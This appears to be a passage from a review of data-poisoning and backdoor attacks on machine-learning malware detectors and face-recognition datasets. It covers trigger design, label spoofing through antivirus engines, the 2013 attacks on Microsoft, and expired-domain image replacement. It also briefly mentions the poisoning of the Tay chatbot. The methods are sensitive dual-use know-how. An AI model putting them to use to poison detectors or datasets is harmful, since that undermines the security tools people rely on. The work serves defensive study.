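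False labels made a large difference. When the attacker added the trigger to malware and labelled it harmless, 91 percent of triggered malware passed MalConv and 90 percent passed AvastNet. This again required 30 percent of the update, and it visibly reduced AvastNet's accuracy on ordinary files, to 87 percent compared with 98 percent after a clean update. An insider who stopped the training earlier could still achieve a 79 percent success rate on MalConv while keeping its accuracy at 94 percent, two percentage points below that of a clean update.

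D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that the correctly labelled trigger failed because these networks keep only the strongest responses to a file and discard the rest, including their response to the trigger. They therefore designed a trigger inside the network instead of in the file. The attacker picks some of the network's internal features and aims for the value

Tᵢ = max(Mᵢ, Gᵢ) + δ

for each feature i, where Mᵢ and Gᵢ are its averages for malware and harmless files, and δ is a small positive number. The target exceeds both averages, so the response is more likely to survive. Software then searches for bytes that produce these values, and the bytes can be different in every file.

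The attack worked on all 4,000 malware files with only 0.1 percent of the update poisoned, but the attacker had to know MalConv's exact parameters. An attacker who knew only the network's design succeeded 32 percent of the time with 9 percent of the update poisoned. If the attacker also had a fifth of the original training data, the success rate rose to 38 percent with 3 percent of the update poisoned.

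These results show that an outsider can't assume that any recognisable mark on enough harmless files will create a backdoor. They don't contradict the results of Severi and colleagues, whose attacker chose influential features instead of random bytes.

### Making harmless files harder to classify

MalConv may also ignore a simple trigger because it doesn't need it. It already recognises most harmless files, so a new mark on them adds little useful information. With the usual training objective, the size of the correction from a harmless file is

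∂L/∂s = p

where L is the training error, s is the log-odds of malware and p is the probability of malware that the network gives the file. A harmless file with p = 0.02 hardly changes the network, while one with p = 0.85 pushes it more than 40 times as hard towards "harmless".

In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploit this by altering harmless programs until the detector classifies them as malware, then adding the trigger. An automatic search tries changes to parts of the file that shouldn't affect how it runs, and keeps those that raise the detector's score. The file is still harmless and should keep that label, so the detector has to learn to classify it as harmless from some other feature. The trigger can serve as that feature because all the poisoned files share it.

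The team updated MalConv and a newer version, MalConvGCG, with 32,000 files, so a poisoning ratio of 1 percent meant 320 files. The table gives average attack success rates over five runs with a random 96-byte trigger. The ranges in the last column cover two ways of placing the changes in the file.

| Network | Poisoning ratio | Trigger alone | Altered files with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5% | 65–73% |
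| MalConv | 10% | 31% | 73–77% |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 27% | 38–46% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Xin and colleagues also report success rates above 90 percent on MalConv at a ratio of 1 percent, but the averages are lower, and the standard deviation between runs was about 20 percentage points. The low rates for the trigger alone agree with D'Onghia and colleagues' finding that MalConv does not easily learn a simple trigger from correctly labelled files. MalConvGCG remained fairly resistant to the random trigger even with the altered files.

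A trigger that other researchers had already optimised to make malware look harmless gave much better results. Its success rate on MalConvGCG at 1 percent was 65 percent without the altered files and over 99 percent with them.

The scanners that label the altered files must still classify them as harmless. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 files of each kind to VirusTotal. Five or more antivirus engines flagged only 1 percent of the files when the search started from random bytes, but 97 percent when it started from pieces of real malware. The backdoor also failed with the malware pieces. The engines evidently did not misclassify the random bytes as MalConv did.

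The attacker doesn't need to know the network's design, but must be able to submit files before the update and see an exact score for each. A product that reports only "harmless" or "malicious" would help the attacker less. Xin and colleagues checked that 1,000 poisoned programs of each kind still had a valid file structure, but did not run them, so their evidence that the programs work is weaker than Severi and colleagues'.

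### Which values and which files

An attacker can also choose to poison harmless programs that already resemble malware. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, compared this with poisoning randomly chosen harmless programs. They kept the trigger's features the same and varied only their values. The trigger used 17 features for EMBER 2018 and 19 for the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, all of which an attacker could plausibly edit. The poisoning ratio was always 1 percent.

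An attack counted as successful only if the clean detector caught the triggered malware and the poisoned one missed it. This excludes triggers that would have worked without poisoning, so the results are clearer evidence of a backdoor than Severi and colleagues' figures. The table gives average success rates over three runs, first for harmless files chosen at random and then for harmless files that resemble malware.

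| Trigger values | EMBER 2018 | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78% → 98% | 16% → 99% |
| Common values with little influence | 70% → 99% | 15% → 99% |
| Severi and colleagues' blended values | 47% → 87% | 7% → 72% |
| High values, near the top of the usual range | 46% → 94% | 10% → 93% |
| Values from a typical harmless file | 6% → 43% | 3% → 67% |

The choice of files matters at least as much as the choice of values, especially on the newer data. With random files, even the strongest values in the table fooled the EMBER2024 detector only about one time in six. With files resembling malware, they succeeded almost every time. This fits the explanation behind RAMP, because the detector is more likely to learn the trigger from files that are hard to classify. Values typical of harmless software were always less effective, though they made the poisoned files harder to filter out.

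Utomo and colleagues produced these figures by changing numbers in a table of features rather than editing actual programs. It would sometimes be impossible to give real files the chosen values, as Severi and colleagues found. To find harmless files that resemble malware, the attacker also needs a fairly good idea of how the detector represents both.

### Malware that enters under the wrong label

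An attacker does not need a trigger if malware gets into the training set labeled "harmless". This may happen when someone alters malware to evade existing detectors and a company then uses those detectors' verdicts to label its training files. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, simulated this with tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs that software had altered to avoid detection. They added some of the altered files to a training set, labeled a chosen share of them "harmless", and tested the resulting detector on other altered files.

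On malware from 17 families, the detector missed 26.1 percent of the altered files before poisoning. After the team added falsely labeled altered files equal to 0.5 percent of the training data, the detector missed 92.8 percent. Its F1 score on ordinary files, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number, stayed at 0.996.

Part of the jump may be due to how the detector was tested. The same five programs altered the malware used for poisoning and for testing, and probably left similar traces in both. The detector could have learned to treat those traces as a sign of harmless software, which would make them an accidental trigger. One of the programs also sometimes produced identical files from different inputs. The team discovered this only after the poisoning experiment, but expects the effect to be small. They also did not check that the altered malware still worked.

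The detector trained on the 17 families was also unusually narrow, finding only 28 percent of the malware in a second, more varied collection. A detector trained on that second collection missed 72.9 percent of altered files even without poisoning. This left less room for an attack to raise that figure, but false labels still did.

When at least 90 percent of the added files were correctly labelled as malware, however, the family detector generally became better at catching altered malware. It became worse when a fifth or more of the files had false labels. On the more varied collection, the detector still improved with a fifth of the labels wrong.

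The danger therefore depends on how often altered files fool the source of the labels. Košťál and Jureček found that most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked resisted the alterations fairly well, while some other engines on VirusTotal were easy to evade. A company that combines the verdicts of several strong products would probably get far fewer false labels than this experiment's worst case assumes.

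## Tests of false labels on real antivirus engines

Most of these malware experiments assume that an outsider can't control the labels. Lan and colleagues list 15 earlier poisoning attacks on malware detectors, of which seven are clean-label attacks. In the other eight, the attacker sets false labels directly. In two studies from 2026, the attacker instead alters a file so that antivirus scanners give it the wrong label, which Lan and colleagues call label spoofing. They tried it on Android apps with a method named AndroVenom. Yang, Wang and colleagues tried it on Windows programs with a method named Bi-Iocane (*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, 2026).

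### Why a small change can flip a label

Antivirus engines combine several methods, but many of their verdicts still come from signatures, which are byte patterns or fingerprints of whole files taken from known malware. An engine A that used nothing else would follow the rule

A(x) = "malicious" if file x contains at least one pattern on the list, otherwise "harmless"

A learned detector turns the file into a feature vector φ(x) and weighs all the numbers in it together. The attacker therefore looks for an altered file x′ such that

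A(x′) ≠ A(x) and φ(x′) ≈ φ(x)

Suppose a malicious program is a million bytes long and the attacker changes nine of them. If those nine bytes belong to the only pattern that the engine recognises, its verdict changes from "malicious" to "harmless". None of the byte frequencies in the file's EMBER2024 feature vector can change by more than 0.0009 percentage points. In this form of targeted poisoning, a detector trained on the altered file gets almost the same numbers as for the original, but with the wrong label, so it tends to misjudge the original as well.

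Independent measurements support the idea that engines react to superficial changes. For *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025), Meng, Wang and colleagues collected 971,000 VirusTotal reports on Android apps they had altered in controlled ways. Re-signing an app with a different certificate does not change its code, but it reduced by about a quarter their measure of how malicious the engines judged the apps to be. They also found that few of VirusTotal's sandboxes, which are meant to run suspicious programs safely, ran the apps.

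Attackers can also add a signature to harmless data. In 2014 the signature of an old computer virus turned up in the Bitcoin blockchain, and Microsoft's scanner removed the file as malware. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues worked out signatures from four commercial products by watching how the products responded to altered malware. Simple byte patterns could approximate 38 percent of the signatures on average. The team planted such patterns in harmless data to make a victim's own scanner delete emails or browser cookies. They were not trying to poison a training set, but their results suggest one difficulty in doing so. A label based on VirusTotal often requires several engines to agree, and only 8 percent of these signatures worked on more than one product.

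### Harmless apps that many engines flag

Lan and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by planting a complete malicious file instead of a pattern. They chose very small files that 21 to 46 engines already recognised, and added one to each of 20,284 harmless apps from Google Play. The planted file gives the app no harmful function. It sits in a part of the app that three widely used feature-extraction methods ignore, so the feature vector doesn't change.

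The team uploaded 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged every one. On average, 13 of the 62 engines called an app malicious. The study's introduction gives an average of 20, but only two other apps, tested individually, had counts that high, with 22 engines flagging each. As a control, the team unpacked and rebuilt all 20,284 apps without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. Software that sorts malware into families put each of the 160 apps in the same family as its planted file, so an attacker can also influence which kind of malware an app is mistaken for.

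The team then tested phone antivirus products on emulators cut off from the internet. Nine of 14 products worked offline, and each of the 19,067 altered apps that could be installed was flagged by at least one of the nine. The study gives the average detection rate as 2 percent, but one product in nine would already be 11 percent. The intended figure may be two products per app.

It is debatable whether these engines made a mistake. An engine that flags an app for containing a known malicious file has correctly detected the file, and a cautious company might want to block the app. But the verdict becomes a false label when someone building a detector treats it as evidence of what the app does.

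### What the false labels did to Android detectors

Lan and colleagues simulated the remaining steps because they didn't want to fill VirusTotal with fake malware. They took about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained detectors on four-fifths of them after changing the labels of some harmless apps to "malicious". At a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, they relabeled 328 apps.

False labels of this kind make a detector give harmless apps higher malware scores. To keep the number of false alarms constant, the builder has to raise the score threshold for flagging an app, and the detector then misses more malware. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless apps.

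| Detector | No poisoning | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Random forest, sequences of system calls | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| Random forest, maps of function calls | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

The study's headline figure is a 15 percent loss of performance at a poisoning ratio of 1 percent. The losses in its table range from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, and each is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs. With a threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, no detector lost more than two points. At a ratio of 10 percent, most of the detectors clearly lost performance, but an attacker would need about 3,300 falsely labelled apps, a fifth of all the harmless apps in the training set.

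Making a detector reject one particular app took far fewer samples. The team added feature vectors of slightly different copies of TikTok to the training set, all labelled as malware. Five copies made up 0.015 percent of the set. At the threshold that allowed 1 percent false alarms, four of the five detectors flagged the real TikTok in all ten runs, and the neural network did so in eight. Detection of actual malware hardly changed.

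With the stricter threshold, results varied much more across detectors. Five copies never worked on the linear model or the boosted trees, but worked in 60 to 90 percent of runs on the other three detectors. It took 500 copies to make the boosted trees flag TikTok every time, and even 1,000 did not make the linear model flag it. A detector used on millions of phones would need a strict threshold, since even a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would produce a great many false alarms.

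This test is also less realistic than the VirusTotal uploads. The copies existed only as feature vectors, each with one extra or altered feature, so no antivirus engine scanned them. TikTok was the only target. An antivirus company could also protect a well-known app by recognising its developer's digital signature, which altered copies lose.

### Changing verdicts in both directions

AndroVenom only makes harmless apps look malicious, and it depends on a part of the app that the detector ignores. Bi-Iocane also makes malware look harmless, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Yang, Wang and colleagues installed 13 antivirus engines on their own computers and scanned many modified versions of each file to find the few bytes that an engine's verdict depended on.

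Overwriting those bytes, about nine per million, got an average of 91 percent of malware past a single engine, and at least 83 percent past every engine. The team also copied short stretches of malware into harmless programs to make engines flag them. This worked on ten of the 13 engines, which flagged an average of 86 percent of the harmless files as malware. Two of the ten flagged only about half, presumably because they look for combinations of patterns.

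The team then combined the changes for all the engines in the same file. Their simulated labelling service marked a file as malicious if any of the 13 engines did, and as harmless otherwise. They altered 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, and every altered version received the label the attacker wanted.

The 30 malicious files were probably easier targets than average. If the engines failed independently, the attack's success rates against each one would imply that only about 28 percent of malware could get past all 13. Failures tend to coincide, but a perfect result for 30 files suggests that the team chose them from files on which the alterations had already worked.

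Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the effect on training with 241,070 Windows files and eight detectors. Some detectors used measured properties like those in EMBER, while others used raw bytes, program instructions or pictures made from the file's contents. The team made slightly different copies of each altered file, added them to the training set with their false labels, and tested the trained detectors on the original targets. The table shows the averages for the eight detectors.

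| Copies per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Malware that passed as harmless | Harmless programs flagged as malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 70% | 71% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 84% | 80% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 85% | 81% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97% | 88% |

The last row gives the study's main result, an average success rate of 92.08 percent. The study reports a poisoning ratio of 0.06 percent per target, which is correct, but the detectors were trained on the copies for all 60 targets at once, about 6,000 files. The evidence that 0.06 percent is enough by itself comes from separate attacks on two programs, the WannaCry ransomware and part of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 copies, all eight detectors misclassified both programs. With five copies, four detectors misclassified WannaCry and six misclassified the Kaspersky program.

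The attack lowered the average F1 score on ordinary files by at most 0.15 percentage points, too little to alert the builder. Six published defences reduced the attack's average success by no more than ten points.

### Why hiding malware is harder than causing false alarms

Both teams tested altered files on VirusTotal, and the results differ sharply depending on the direction of the attack.

| Files | Average detections before | Average detections after |
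|---|---|---|
| 160 harmless Android apps | 0 | 13 |
| 30 harmless Windows programs | 0 | 25.90 |
| 30 malicious Windows programs | 52.40 | 29.43 |

Whether these counts make a file malware depends on the labeling rule. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 93 papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's verdicts. Of these, 82 counted how many engines flagged a file, and 50 labeled it malware if a single engine did. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four engines. Joyce and colleagues required five unrelated products for EMBER2024, and Yang, Wang and colleagues mention a threshold of about ten as common. On average, the altered harmless files exceeded all these thresholds. They would not have been labeled malware under the rule used in a few of the papers Zhu and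 colleagues surveyed, which required at least half of the engines to flag a file.

The altered malware still had 29 detections, which also exceeded the usual thresholds, so it would have entered a training set with the correct label. Its detections fell by 23, although the team had studied only 13 engines. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that some groups of engines give strongly correlated verdicts and that some engines seem to follow others. In 2010, following other engines led companies to copy false detections.

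An attacker can cause a false alarm by adding something to a file that only a handful of engines recognise, but a file is labelled harmless under Joyce and colleagues' rule only if every product misses it. If the attacker could fool each engine 91 percent of the time, as in the local tests, and the engines failed independently, the chance of fooling all 52 that detected the original malware would be 0.91⁵², or less than 1 percent. The chance would be higher if the engines' failures were correlated, but the attacker would first need to study many more than 13 products. Yang, Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that changes for about 70 engines would still alter only 0.063 percent of a file, but they do not present this as proof that the attack would work.

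An attack that works on local copies of antivirus engines may also fail on VirusTotal, which often runs different versions of the same engines. In one case reported by Lan and colleagues, three phone antivirus products flagged an altered app that the same companies' engines on VirusTotal had passed.

Raising the threshold would not solve the builder's problem. The threshold would have to be at least 26 to keep the average altered harmless program out of the malware class. The altered malware averaged only about 29 detections, so many of those files would probably fall below the threshold and count as harmless.

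The sources of training data make hiding malware harder still. Lan and colleagues explain that researchers often take harmless Android apps from Google Play and harmless Windows programs from a moderated software collection, and use VirusTotal mainly for malware. Disguised malware on VirusTotal would not enter the harmless part of such a training set even if no engine detected it, but a harmless app falsely flagged there would enter the malicious part through the normal process. Datasets such as EMBER2024, which use scans to label both harmless and malicious files, are more exposed to disguised malware.

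The failed evasion test does not rule out false "harmless" labels, because Yang, Wang and colleagues started with malware that most engines already detected. *MASCOT* (2025) describes malicious programs that researchers compiled from source code and uploaded to VirusTotal. No engine detected 9.9 percent of the 1,161 programs for which the researchers obtained results. An attacker with a new program might therefore have few or no detections to remove, but neither of the 2026 studies tested this case.

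Hiding malware harms the detector's users, who may run a dangerous program, while false alarms mainly harm the developer of a legitimate program and anyone who needs it. They also waste the time of analysts, who look for malicious behaviour that isn't there. Lan and colleagues suggest that a competitor could use false alarms to ruin a product's reputation, or that a government could use them to suppress an app while citing security.

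### From a false label to a poisoned detector

Neither team showed that any company had collected the altered files and trained a detector on them. Both teams inserted the poisoned samples into their own training sets, and Lan and colleagues told VirusTotal's users that the team's uploads were synthetic and later had the files deleted. VirusTotal makes submitted files available to some customers, so altered files could reach a company's training set that way. It is not known how many copies a detector's builder would select, or whether checks for duplicates or a manual review would remove them first.

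A false label would also have to last until the builder collected it. Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 files for more than a year and found that only 9 percent kept the same verdict from every engine after day 50. But over half of the changes reversed the next day, and labels were much steadier when they depended on whether the number of engines flagging a file reached a suitable threshold. Random changes would therefore probably not remove the false label from a harmless program with 26 detections. A correction by the antivirus companies might remove it, but neither 2026 study tracked how long the false verdicts lasted. In 104 of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, researchers used a single snapshot of the verdicts, so they would have missed any later correction.

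The number of copies needed in a commercial training set is also uncertain, because the Bi-Iocane team did not vary the size of its training set. In its experiments, 100 copies were about 0.06 percent of the data. The same share of ten million files would be 6,000 near-copies of one program, which would be much easier to notice. If 100 copies were enough regardless of the size of the set, the attack would be far more practical.

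The choice of targets also limits how far the evasion results apply to real attacks. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the poisoned detectors on the original files from which they had made the poisoned copies. The result is useful to someone who wants a particular legitimate program blocked, because the victim distributes that exact program. Malware authors have less use for a detector that misses one old file, especially when more than 50 engines already detect it. They would want their next program to pass, and its features might be quite different. The team did not test new versions or other members of the same malware family. They also did not require the altered malware to run, because it was only used as training data. If the changes broke some of those programs, the scanners' "harmless" labels for them were arguably correct, even though training on those labels led the detectors to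 accept the working originals.

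## Incidents and measurements at real data sources

The label-spoofing experiments of 2026 had precedents outside the laboratory. In the years up to 2013, unknown people repeatedly sent antivirus companies harmless files made to look like malware, and some products flagged legitimate software as a result. The companies were copying one another's verdicts or generating detection rules automatically, so most of these cases were not attacks on machine learning. None of the published accounts shows that the files changed a trained model.

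### Tests of copied verdicts

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. Kaspersky repeated the test for a press event in early 2010. It made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

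Fourteen is the highest count, not the average. ESET, a competitor whose product had flagged none of the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies detected only one or two of them. At least one company called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Securelist concedes that some of the detections probably came from aggressive general rules, which sometimes flag unfamiliar programs. Kaspersky's account gives no count for the ten files without a false detection, which could have served as a control. The test is good evidence that some companies copied verdicts, but it doesn't reliably show how many did.

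Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without planting a verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web never flagged them. If his account is right, a false verdict can spread even when it starts as an honest mistake. The only evidence is Sharov's recollection, more than three years later, of a test with two files.

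Both tests matter for training labels, though neither involved a learned detector. A builder who requires five engines to agree before labeling a file malicious is relying on them not to make the same mistake. Suppose that 60 engines each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless files. If their mistakes are independent, five or more engines will flag about one harmless file in 3,000. If four of the engines always copy a fifth, five or more will flag at least one in 100.

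The companies had a commercial reason to copy other scanners' detections. According to Securelist, magazines preferred cheap tests with huge collections of files, and the testers could check only some of those files by hand. They judged the rest by the reputation of the source and other scanners' results, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose points. Kaspersky and ESET experts later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that scanning a file with many products is useful but does not replace checking what the file is.

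### The attack on Microsoft in 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. The day before, someone had submitted hundreds of altered but harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware.

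Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain how altered files led Microsoft's system to flag genuine programs. The system collected files, checked them with other companies' scanners, combined the results with each file's reputation and wrote new signatures automatically. It classified the altered files as disguised malware, but the signature it wrote matched harmless code that the genuine programs also contained. A partner company copied a signature and flagged legitimate software too.

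This is the best-documented field case in either domain. Microsoft's own engineers described it, with dates, the names of the affected programs and the changes they made afterwards. It follows the same course as the false-alarm attacks in the 2026 experiments, except that the error entered an automatically written signature. The engineers mention automatic classification but do not say that any part of it was a trained model, so the case confirms that attackers can get false labels into a real company's data but does not show that those labels corrupt a learned detector.

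The submissions continued. Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered harmless files between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 junk files from the end of April to October. They assume that the junk files were meant to find weaknesses in the short fingerprints that Microsoft used to identify malware. One junk file nearly caused another false alarm. Microsoft switched to a stricter fingerprint and stopped treating some detections by other companies as evidence. It also searched three months of records for signs that someone had used its product as a weapon, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

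Two of the crafted files were in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory. Antivirus companies had passed them to services that collect samples, which passed them on to testers. A training set assembled from the same services could have included them too. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018), a talk about defending Microsoft's machine-learning detectors, cites the 2013 attacks and artificial traffic meant to give a digital certificate a good reputation quickly. Microsoft staff evidently saw the older attacks as relevant to machine learning, even though the documented damage came from signatures.

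### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported, citing two anonymous former employees, that Kaspersky had carried out such attacks for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said the company had assigned researchers to study competitors' products, add malicious code to common harmless files and send the results anonymously to VirusTotal. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that the attacks were partly meant to punish smaller companies that copied Kaspersky's detections.

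Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that its only such experiment was the public one in 2010, and that it had itself been a victim in 2012. It told Reuters that in the 2012 attack, an unknown party got its software to flag files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

The attacks themselves are much better supported than the accusation. Besides Microsoft's account, Reuters had earlier interviews with managers at two other companies:

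- AVG's former chief technology officer said that the company received waves of bad samples about four times a year for some four years, the last in early 2013. They stopped after AVG improved its filters and its detection engine.
- Avast's chief operating officer said that employees had found many doctored network drivers, with versions for different languages. He suspected well-equipped malware writers who were amusing themselves.

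AVG's four years match the period the two former employees called the peak, but timing alone does not identify an attacker. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the printer incident. A manager at Symantec, another antivirus company, said in a tweet quoted by SecurityWeek that his company had investigated the attacks and had some suspects, but Kaspersky was not among them.

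John Hawes of the industry publication Virus Bulletin doubted that a rival would bother. He told SecurityWeek that a false alarm would seriously damage a competitor's reputation only if it involved a major file, such as one that Windows needs to run. The printer incident weakens that argument a little, since it affected hundreds of thousands of customers without involving Windows itself. The accounts of two anonymous witnesses, set against a firm denial, don't establish who was responsible.

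The total harm from the attacks is also unclear. Antivirus products produce false alarms for many reasons, and security executives told Reuters that companies often catch them after only a few customers notice. Hawes said in 2015 that false alarms had become considerably less likely to spread from one product to another. In the 2026 tests on VirusTotal, however, many engines still flagged harmless programs that contained pieces of malware.

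### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

A later case is often listed as an example of data poisoning. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of related programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They had identical text strings and compilation times, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one original program into many variants.

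MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the incident to 2020 and lists the attacker as unknown. According to its record, several antivirus companies assigned the variants to the ransomware family even though most of the variants would not run. The record also describes the variants as having "poisoned the dataset" that learned models use to recognise the family. But it names no model or company, gives no error rate before or after the uploads, and has no references. The earliest version, MITRE's *Added VirusTotal Case*, listed the poisoning of the models themselves as a step in the attack and gave its source as "None".

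The AVID database also lists the case, as *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023). The entry repeats MITRE's description almost word for word and credits the same McAfee team, so it does not independently confirm the case.

McAfee's observation that someone uploaded a batch of artificial variants, which scanners labelled as ransomware, is credible, but the effect on a detector is less clear. A variant that runs is ransomware, so its label is correct. A broken variant is harmless in practice but still contains most of the ransomware's code, so a static detector that learned to flag it would probably also flag working copies. The most plausible damage is that hundreds of near-copies would give one family too much weight in training, or that a detector would learn traces of the rewriting tool instead of the ransomware. The uploader may not have intended any damage, since someone testing whether rewritten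 ransomware could escape detection would have left the same evidence.

### Expired web addresses in lists of faces

The best field evidence for face recognition comes from Carlini and colleagues, who measured how easily an outsider could get pictures into existing datasets. They examined three older lists of web addresses and names, and counted a domain as expired if four lookups, from two data centres in May and August 2022, all found no record of it. They then calculated how many of the images a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

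| List | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |

To find out how many people an attacker could still reach, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for a year, answering each one with an error message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of the listed images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for listed images. This rule misses anyone who spreads a download over several addresses, so the real numbers may be higher.

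An attacker with $1,000 could therefore have controlled about 190 images in PubFig, 610 in FaceScrub and 4,400 in VGG Face. Each total exceeds the 57 photographs that were enough in the 2017 experiments on classifiers, but those photographs were all labeled with the same name, and someone who buys a domain cannot choose the names attached to its images. VGG Face covers 2,622 people, so 4,400 images spread evenly would come to fewer than two per person. The attacker would need a domain with many pictures of the same person, such as an abandoned fan site, and might have to choose whom to impersonate based on which domains were available.

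Carlini and colleagues tested the complete attack on a model that learns from images and captions, using LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images. They replaced images only in their own copy, choosing ones hosted on domains they could have bought for a total of $1,000. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025 percent of the list, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60 percent of cases. They did not train a face recogniser on replaced pictures, so for face lists the study shows that an attacker could replace pictures but does not demonstrate a working backdoor.

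### Does the gap remain?

The proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of a file changes. The maker of a list publishes H(x) for each original image x, and the download software keeps a new copy x′ only if

H(x′) = H(x)

PubFig and FaceScrub already came with such hashes, although PubFig added them only in a later version. The hashes gave little protection because neither list had official download software. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each list and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program. VGG Face had no hashes.

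After the team warned the makers of ten datasets, six began to publish hashes of their images, all of them for lists of captioned pictures rather than faces. The team also added an optional check to the download tool that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. In 2023, after the first version of the study was public, three more large image datasets appeared without hashes. By the study's last count, the risk of downloading altered images had fallen for captioned-image datasets but remained for most people downloading the face lists.

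Checking downloaded images against their original hashes can reject images that have changed for harmless reasons. When researchers downloaded a captioned dataset from 2018 again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or recompressed the rest. A strict check would have discarded 62 percent of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. A hash also cannot detect an image that was already poisoned or labelled with the wrong name when the dataset's maker computed the hash.

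Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In the 2018 dataset they found one, which belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found none, but about 183 million images had changed, on 4.2 million domains, and they could inspect only a few thousand of these domains. They did not report such a search for the three face lists, so we can infer little about face data from their finding no evidence of an attack.

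### Why the lack of reported face poisoning is weak evidence

Four of the first 22 case studies in MITRE ATLAS are about face recognition, and none of them is a confirmed case of poisoned training data. In the closest case, an outside researcher found in 2020 that anyone could register an account on a private code repository of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces. The repository contained passwords and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. According to the ATLAS record, someone with access to training data could have made the recogniser misidentify people. The record contains no report of tampering, so the case is evidence only of poor security.

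How much the silence means depends on how often an attack would become public. Let p be the probability that someone notices an attack, traces it to the training data and publishes the finding. If attacks come to light independently, the chance that n of them produce no report is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack had a 50 percent chance of being reported, five attacks would all go unreported only about 3 percent of the time, so a lack of reports would be reassuring. But if that chance were 1 percent, there could be 69 attacks and still a 50 percent chance of no reports.

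p is probably low. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary photographs, and an intrusion that uses it looks like one of the false matches that every face recogniser sometimes makes. To prove that a backdoor was responsible, an investigator would need the original training photographs, which a company that bought a finished network may not have. Victims may also prefer to keep quiet. According to Kaspersky Lab, the antivirus companies discussed the attacks against them at a private meeting in October 2013, and much of what the public knows about AVG and Avast comes from a news story two years later.

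Publicly known poisoning incidents tend to be conspicuous. ATLAS includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it abusive language until it began to produce such language itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The harm was obvious because the attackers wanted people to see it, whereas someone who plants a backdoor in a face recogniser wants it to go unnoticed.

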